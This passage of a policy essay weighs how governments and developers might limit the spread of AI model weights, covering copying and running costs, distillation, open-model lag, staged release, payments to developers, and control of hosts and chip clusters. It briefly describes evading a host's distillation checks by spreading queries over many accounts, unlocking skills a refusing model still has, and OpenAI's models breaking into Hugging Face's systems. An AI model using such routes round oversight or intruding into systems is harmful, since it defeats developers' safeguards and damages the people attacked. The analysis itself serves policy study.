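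Individuals could probably do more than the known cases suggest, because police and reporters notice 32 engineers at an airport more easily than a consultant who solves one problem and goes home. Iran may eventually provide better evidence. If it builds an advanced warhead quickly with new staff, the Institute's view that only a few people held the knowledge will look wrong. A long delay would be harder to interpret, because the attacks destroyed laboratories and archives as well as killing the people who used them.

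## What moves with a copied model, and whom controls can still reach

Unlike the weapon designs that reached Libya and North Korea, a copied model can be put to use the same day on a computer with enough AI chips. But the chips don't come with the file, and chips that one group is using aren't available to another. A government that can no longer recall a model may still have some influence over who gets the hardware to run it and over what developers publish next.

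### What the file contains and what it lacks

Besides abilities such as writing code, a weights file may carry some of the know-how that experts struggle to write down. Before OpenAI published the weights of its model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested several models on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. Zhang (2026) reports in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

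This counts against Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's doubt that a technology could hold such knowledge. But the models only answered questions, and someone who can explain why a cell culture died may not be able to keep one alive.

The file comes without chips, electricity, a laboratory, or access to the search engines and other tools that a model uses. It also lacks the software needed to run the model, but other people supply that for free. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July 2026, the open-source project vLLM had software ready to run it the same day. Outsiders were also improving the way K3 ran from that first day. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes a small helper model, trained by a company called Inferact, that drafts the next few words for K3 to check. On 16 chips, the helper raised K3's output from 118 to 370 tokens a second (a token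 is a word or part of one).

### Copying a model, running it and training another

A model with a trillion weights, each taking up one byte, is a one-terabyte file, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it over a line that carries a billion bits a second takes about 2.2 hours. To run the model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold all the weights in the memory of its AI chips. A chip with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold 8 percent of the file, so running the model takes at least thirteen of these chips.

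Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, but Moonshot stored most of them at half a byte each. Hyperstack, a company that rents out AI chips, measured the files at 1,561 gigabytes.

| | Round-number example | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| Size of the file | 1,000 gigabytes | 1,561 gigabytes |
| Time to copy over a one-gigabit line | 2.2 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 80-gigabyte chips needed to hold it | 13 | 20 |
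| 80-gigabyte chips in Hyperstack's set-up | | 32 |

The chips beyond the minimum leave room for the text the model is working on. Hyperstack used Nvidia's H100, which the official instructions for K3 don't mention, and charged $64 an hour for all 32. Newer chips have more memory, so K3 needs fewer of them. According to vLLM, K3 barely fits on a machine with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, or needs at least 16 of the slightly older B200 chips.

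At Hyperstack's price, running one copy for a year costs about $560,000. That is too much for most hobbyists, but a criminal group that needed the model for a week would pay less than $11,000.

Training a model like K3 from scratch is much harder. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight used for each token of training data. K3 uses about 104 billion of its weights for each token. If Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, which is a guess, training took about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations (6 × 104 billion × 30 trillion). An H100 might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so the 32 chips that can run K3 would need about 46 years to train it. About 6,000 chips could do it in three months, for about $26 million at Hyperstack's price. The developer would also have to pay for data, staff and failed experiments.

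Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* goes too far in claiming that people who have a model's weights "can use it but not improve upon it". The arithmetic supports this only for people who start from nothing. In October 2026 Moonshot introduced a better model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as K3 with a lot of extra training. Anyone who had downloaded K3 could have started from the same file. Most lacked Moonshot's chips, staff and training exercises, so they had a head start on a successor but not the means to finish it.

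### How long closed models stay ahead

K3.1 Pro was the leading open-weight model at the start of December 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index of test results to find when a publicly available closed model first matched each open one. K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December, up from 64 when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and the lag will keep growing until a better open model appears. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

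Other measures give somewhat longer lags for the best open models. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its general index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag for hacking at six to seven months.

Raschka adds that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The public may therefore be more than 93 days behind the best model in existence.

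### Distillation

Developers can also copy a model's skill from its answers. In distillation, a developer sends a large set of questions to one model, the teacher, then adjusts the weights of another model, the student, until it tends to give similar answers. The student will have different weights and may be much smaller, but it can perform nearly as well as the teacher on the kinds of questions the developer asked.

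The teacher model's developer may not notice. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each are about four gigabytes of text, roughly 1/390 the size of K3's file, and they are sent out the same way as any other customer's answers. A company that hosts a model can limit how much each account uses, look for suspicious patterns and hide the model's intermediate reasoning, but a determined buyer can spread the questions over many accounts.

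Refusals offer some protection. If the teacher model won't explain how to grow a pathogen, the student model gets no examples of such explanations, but it may still pick up general problem-solving skills that would help with the task.

The nearest Soviet equivalent to a hosted model answering questions was teaching foreign students, which was slow and which Moscow could stop by refusing them visas. A hosted model can answer thousands of customers at once, and its developer earns money from their questions.

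People disagree about how much of open models' progress comes from distillation. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, writes that if the accusations of distillation are right, closed developers are paying for much of the work behind open models. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, notes that some people doubt the accusations because of the timing and the method's technical limits, while others have found evidence for them. If distillation explains much of the rapid catching up, a developer that restricts access to its best model also slows the open models that would have been trained on its outputs. Otherwise, the restriction mainly prevents direct misuse.

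### Finding, paying, checking and stopping

Redirecting weapons scientists began with finding the people who had dangerous skills, and the ISTC had to trust the scientists' institutes to certify who had them. The developer of a closed model can instead keep its own log of every person and program that reads the weights. Nobody can list everyone who has a published model, because one person can download the file and pass it to a hundred others.

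Officials could instead look for the machines needed to run K3, because a copy is of little use without them. This works less well for small models. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models in July 2025 were about 400 times larger than others. A model with 1/400 of K3's file size would take up about four gigabytes and run on a laptop.

Payment might persuade an engineer not to steal a file or a company not to publish one, but it can do nothing about a file that is already public.

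Hosted models are easier to check than scientists were, because the ISTC could check scientists only on the days they charged to its projects. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can record every request and answer and, as Zhang explains, update its filters. But the developer can't tell from the records why someone asked, since a hospital's security engineer and a criminal may both ask about flaws in the same software. If someone downloads the model and runs it on their own computer, the developer doesn't have even those records.

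Developers can test a model before releasing it, but Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian members of parliament in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous, not that it is safe. The same month, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 model might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

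It is also harder to know when controls on a model can end, because a model file doesn't lose capabilities the way scientists lose skills as they age or stop using them. The best reason to end restrictions on a closed model is that an open model can do the same things, so restricting the closed one achieves little. For a closed model with leading hacking skills released in April 2026, Epoch AI's estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones implies that an open model would match it in October or November, though an unusually large advance could take longer to match.

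A mistake would also be harder to correct. The State Department could resume grants to an institute that ran short of money after its support ended, but a developer can't withdraw a dangerous model it has published. *Open Questions On Open Weights* nevertheless argues against trying to ban open weights now. It predicts that the first serious hacking or a small biological attack would frighten governments into acting, and that campaigning for a ban before then would waste political influence. But a ban at that point would stop only new releases, and the model that caused the alarm would remain in circulation. The essay also concedes that AI might improve so fast that no small attack comes before a very large one becomes possible.

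### Laboratory staff

Employees of AI laboratories are the closest counterparts to the Soviet scientists. Their employer knows who they are, already pays them and can dismiss them. Good pay and careful vetting make theft less likely, and technical limits make it slower. If a developer limits outgoing traffic to ten megabits a second on the servers that hold its weights, sending out a file the size of K3's weights takes about two weeks instead of an afternoon, and someone may notice in that time.

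A cap does not stop anyone from carrying a hard drive out of the building, so the developer has to control physical access as well. It also cannot keep an employee from taking research ideas to a rival, which is partly why MIRI's draft treaty would have officials interview researchers. None of these measures helps if the developer decides to publish the weights itself.

### Developers deciding what to publish

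Several developers restricted or delayed access to their models in 2026. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it was restricting access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in software. It kept the weights and offered selected users hosted access through a scheme called Project Glasswing. These users therefore have no copy of the weights that could leak, as LLaMA's did.

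The restriction depended on one company's judgement and its willingness to give up sales. Herzog, Berke and colleagues argue in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (2026) that AI companies usually learn of serious dangers long before governments can respond, but have often stopped short of restricting models that make money. In June, Herzog and colleagues proposed a standing forum in which developers and outside security experts would decide together which new abilities need closer scrutiny or limits. The proposal followed a meeting of more than 100 experts at Asilomar in California, which began the day after Anthropic's announcement.

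The forum would deal with a problem that redirection also faced. The Soviet institutes knew what their staff could do, while the donors knew more about which skills a foreign weapons programme might want. Similarly, a developer may discover that its model can plan an unusual experiment without knowing whether that step has ever delayed a weapons programme. A weapons specialist might know, but would not have seen the test results. Bringing the two together should lead to better decisions, at least by the companies that attend, though companies that stay away could still publish what they like.

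For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot instead removed hacking-related material from the training data and exercises but kept general programming skills. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the model scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without these measures. The failure rate therefore doubled, from 9.5 to 19 percent.

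Redirection had no equivalent of filtering a skill out of a model, because nobody could make a physicist forget how to design a warhead. Filtering should also last longer than teaching a model to refuse, since a model that refuses still has the skill and others can unlock it. But people who have the weights can train the missing skill back in, and the filtered K3.1 Pro was still better at hacking than the model before it.

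Moonshot said it aims "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Under that rule, the company may publish any model that is worse at hacking than the best existing model, open or closed. Each time a closed developer builds a better one, the rule permits a more capable open model. Even if every open-weight developer followed it, the rule would delay the spread of hacking skills without limiting how capable open models could become.

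The French company Mistral released its Large 4 model in stages. Developers, cybersecurity teams and governments could try a preview from 6 October, according to Slashdot's *Mistral Unveils New 'Le Chonk' AI Model* (2026). Mistral then spent three weeks on further training, which improved the model's scores for programming and cyber defence, before it published the weights. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the release on 29 October. A preview gives defenders some time to find and repair flaws and gives the developer a last chance to decide against publishing the weights, but three weeks is very little time for either.

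Staged release and the tiers that Özcan and colleagues propose both require a developer to stop if the results are bad. OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss-120b suggests that a developer may not. Özcan and colleagues praised the company for delaying the model over safety concerns. According to Zhang, OpenAI then concluded in its own report that the release could add new biological risks, and published the weights anyway. It may have judged that the added danger was small because comparable open models were already available, but the next developer can use gpt-oss-120b to justify a release in the same way.

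### Could someone pay a developer not to publish?

Suppose a government had decided in October 2026 that K3.1 Pro was too dangerous to publish and had offered Moonshot money to keep the weights private. Moonshot was already selling hosted access and could have continued, so the government would have had to pay only what Moonshot expected to gain from publishing, not the full value of the model.

It is hard to estimate how much it would take to pay a developer not to publish its weights. Özcan and colleagues suggest that some developers publish weights to attract users or increase demand for their other products, while others believe in open science or think that public scrutiny finds more flaws. Money may not persuade developers with the last two motives to withhold their weights.

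The commercial stakes are large. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that K3 and another Chinese open model can do many of the tasks that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annual revenue. If a developer thought publishing its model would win it business worth just 1 percent of that, withholding the model would mean giving up $650 million a year, about three-quarters of what all donors committed to the ISTC in its first seventeen years.

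A developer in financial trouble might accept much less. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicted that Chinese open-weight laboratories would be the first to have difficulty raising money, perhaps before the end of the year. Their position would then be a little like that of the Soviet institutes in 1992. But Artzi thinks Chinese industrial policy probably supports these companies, so a foreign government could end up bidding against Beijing. An American payment to Moonshot would also need China's consent, as the ISTC needed Russia's.

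Payment could also create the danger it was meant to reduce, much as American grants helped some weapons institutes recruit younger staff. A company could train a dangerous model because it expected the government to pay it to keep the model private. The government might refuse to pay for any model trained after a fixed date, but within a year that rule would exclude nearly all the models it was worried about.

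Even a successful deal would work only until a rival published a similar model. On Raschka's figures, closed models reached Ergo's score 84 days before they reached K3.1 Pro's. If Amazon improved at the same rate from 3 December, it would have an open model as good as K3.1 Pro by late February 2027. Paying Moonshot not to publish on 4 November would then have delayed the release of an open model that good by less than four months. The delay would probably be shorter, because another developer could match K3.1 Pro before Amazon did.

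A longer delay would require every capable developer to accept payment. Suppose there are five of them and the delay is worth $1 billion to the government. Once four have accepted, the fifth can ask for almost $1 billion, because its release would make the other four payments worthless. Each has a reason to wait and be last, so together they could demand nearly $5 billion for something worth $1 billion. The ISTC avoided this problem because a grant to one physicist could do some good even if another physicist refused a grant.

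A law could stop a rival more cheaply than a payment could, but only in the country that passed it. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) considered export controls, licences, compulsory staged release and bans on publishing weights. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* warns that the dangers would persist if other countries able to develop such models did not restrict them too. It adds that strict rules could drive investment and talent abroad, and that some people consider publishing weights to be speech protected by the US constitution. According to Mozilla, officials in Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

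In October 2026 China proposed to ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and to restrict exports of AI tools that find software flaws. AsiaOne does not report whether publishing a general-purpose model like K3.1 Pro would count as an export. If it did, and the United States adopted a similar rule, the two countries' rules would cover most of the leading developers. Mistral, in France, would still be free to publish, so the European Union would have to join them. Such an agreement would resemble arms control more than redirection, although payments might help persuade a reluctant developer to accept it.

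### Hosts and download sites

Many people use open-weight models without downloading them, by sending requests to a company that runs the model on its own machines. One such host, Fireworks, handles more than 40 trillion tokens a day, which Cloutier and colleagues say is twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March. A few large hosts therefore serve a large share of open-model users. They could check customers' identities, look for signs of misuse and close accounts, much as Anthropic does with its own models.

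A host also gives victims someone to hold responsible. Artzi makes this point about Hugging Face, which could turn to OpenAI after OpenAI's models broke into its systems. When a criminal runs a downloaded model in private, the victim may never learn which model it was.

But a host's control ends when the customer leaves. Someone whom Fireworks turns away can copy K3 to rented chips in 3.5 hours and run it there. The company renting out the chips may know only that a customer is using 32 of them, because the customer installs and runs the model. It can refuse to rent to people it cannot identify, but a competitor may accept them.

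Sites that distribute the files, such as Hugging Face, have even less control. Removing a model would deter casual users and make it harder for others to find a copy they trust, but people who already had the file could still share it directly, as they did with LLaMA.

### Owners of large chip clusters

Chip time spent on one job can't be spent on another, as was true of the scientists' working time. A government could therefore in principle pay a cluster's owner to use it for approved work, as the ISTC paid physicists to build gas detectors. Reserving 6,000 chips for a year would cost about $105 million at Hyperstack's price. But the customer the government wanted to keep out could still rent from someone else, and if governments paid well for idle chips, companies would build more of them. Owners' refusals to rent to such a customer, like developers' promises not to publish, are much more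 effective if nearly all owners or developers take part.

Where chip owners cooperate, they can limit how much people do with a model that is already public. A cluster of 6,000 H100s could run about 185 copies of K3, enough for a large hacking campaign, whereas a group with 32 chips can run only one. Owners can also notice when a customer wants thousands of chips for months, which may mean the customer is training a new model. A cluster of 6,000 H100s is hard to hide because each chip draws up to 700 watts, so together they can use more than four megawatts before cooling.

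The 32 chips that run a single copy draw about 22 kilowatts, no more than an electric car charger, and a private owner can switch them on without anyone's permission. Control over clusters may therefore do little to stop a user who needs only one copy, such as a group looking for advice on growing a pathogen.

Its power over training may also weaken. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, as MIRI's draft treaty assumes, the number of chips needed to train a model like K3 in three months would fall from 6,000 to about 220 within three years. Owners of that few chips would be much harder to find, and there would be many more of them to persuade.
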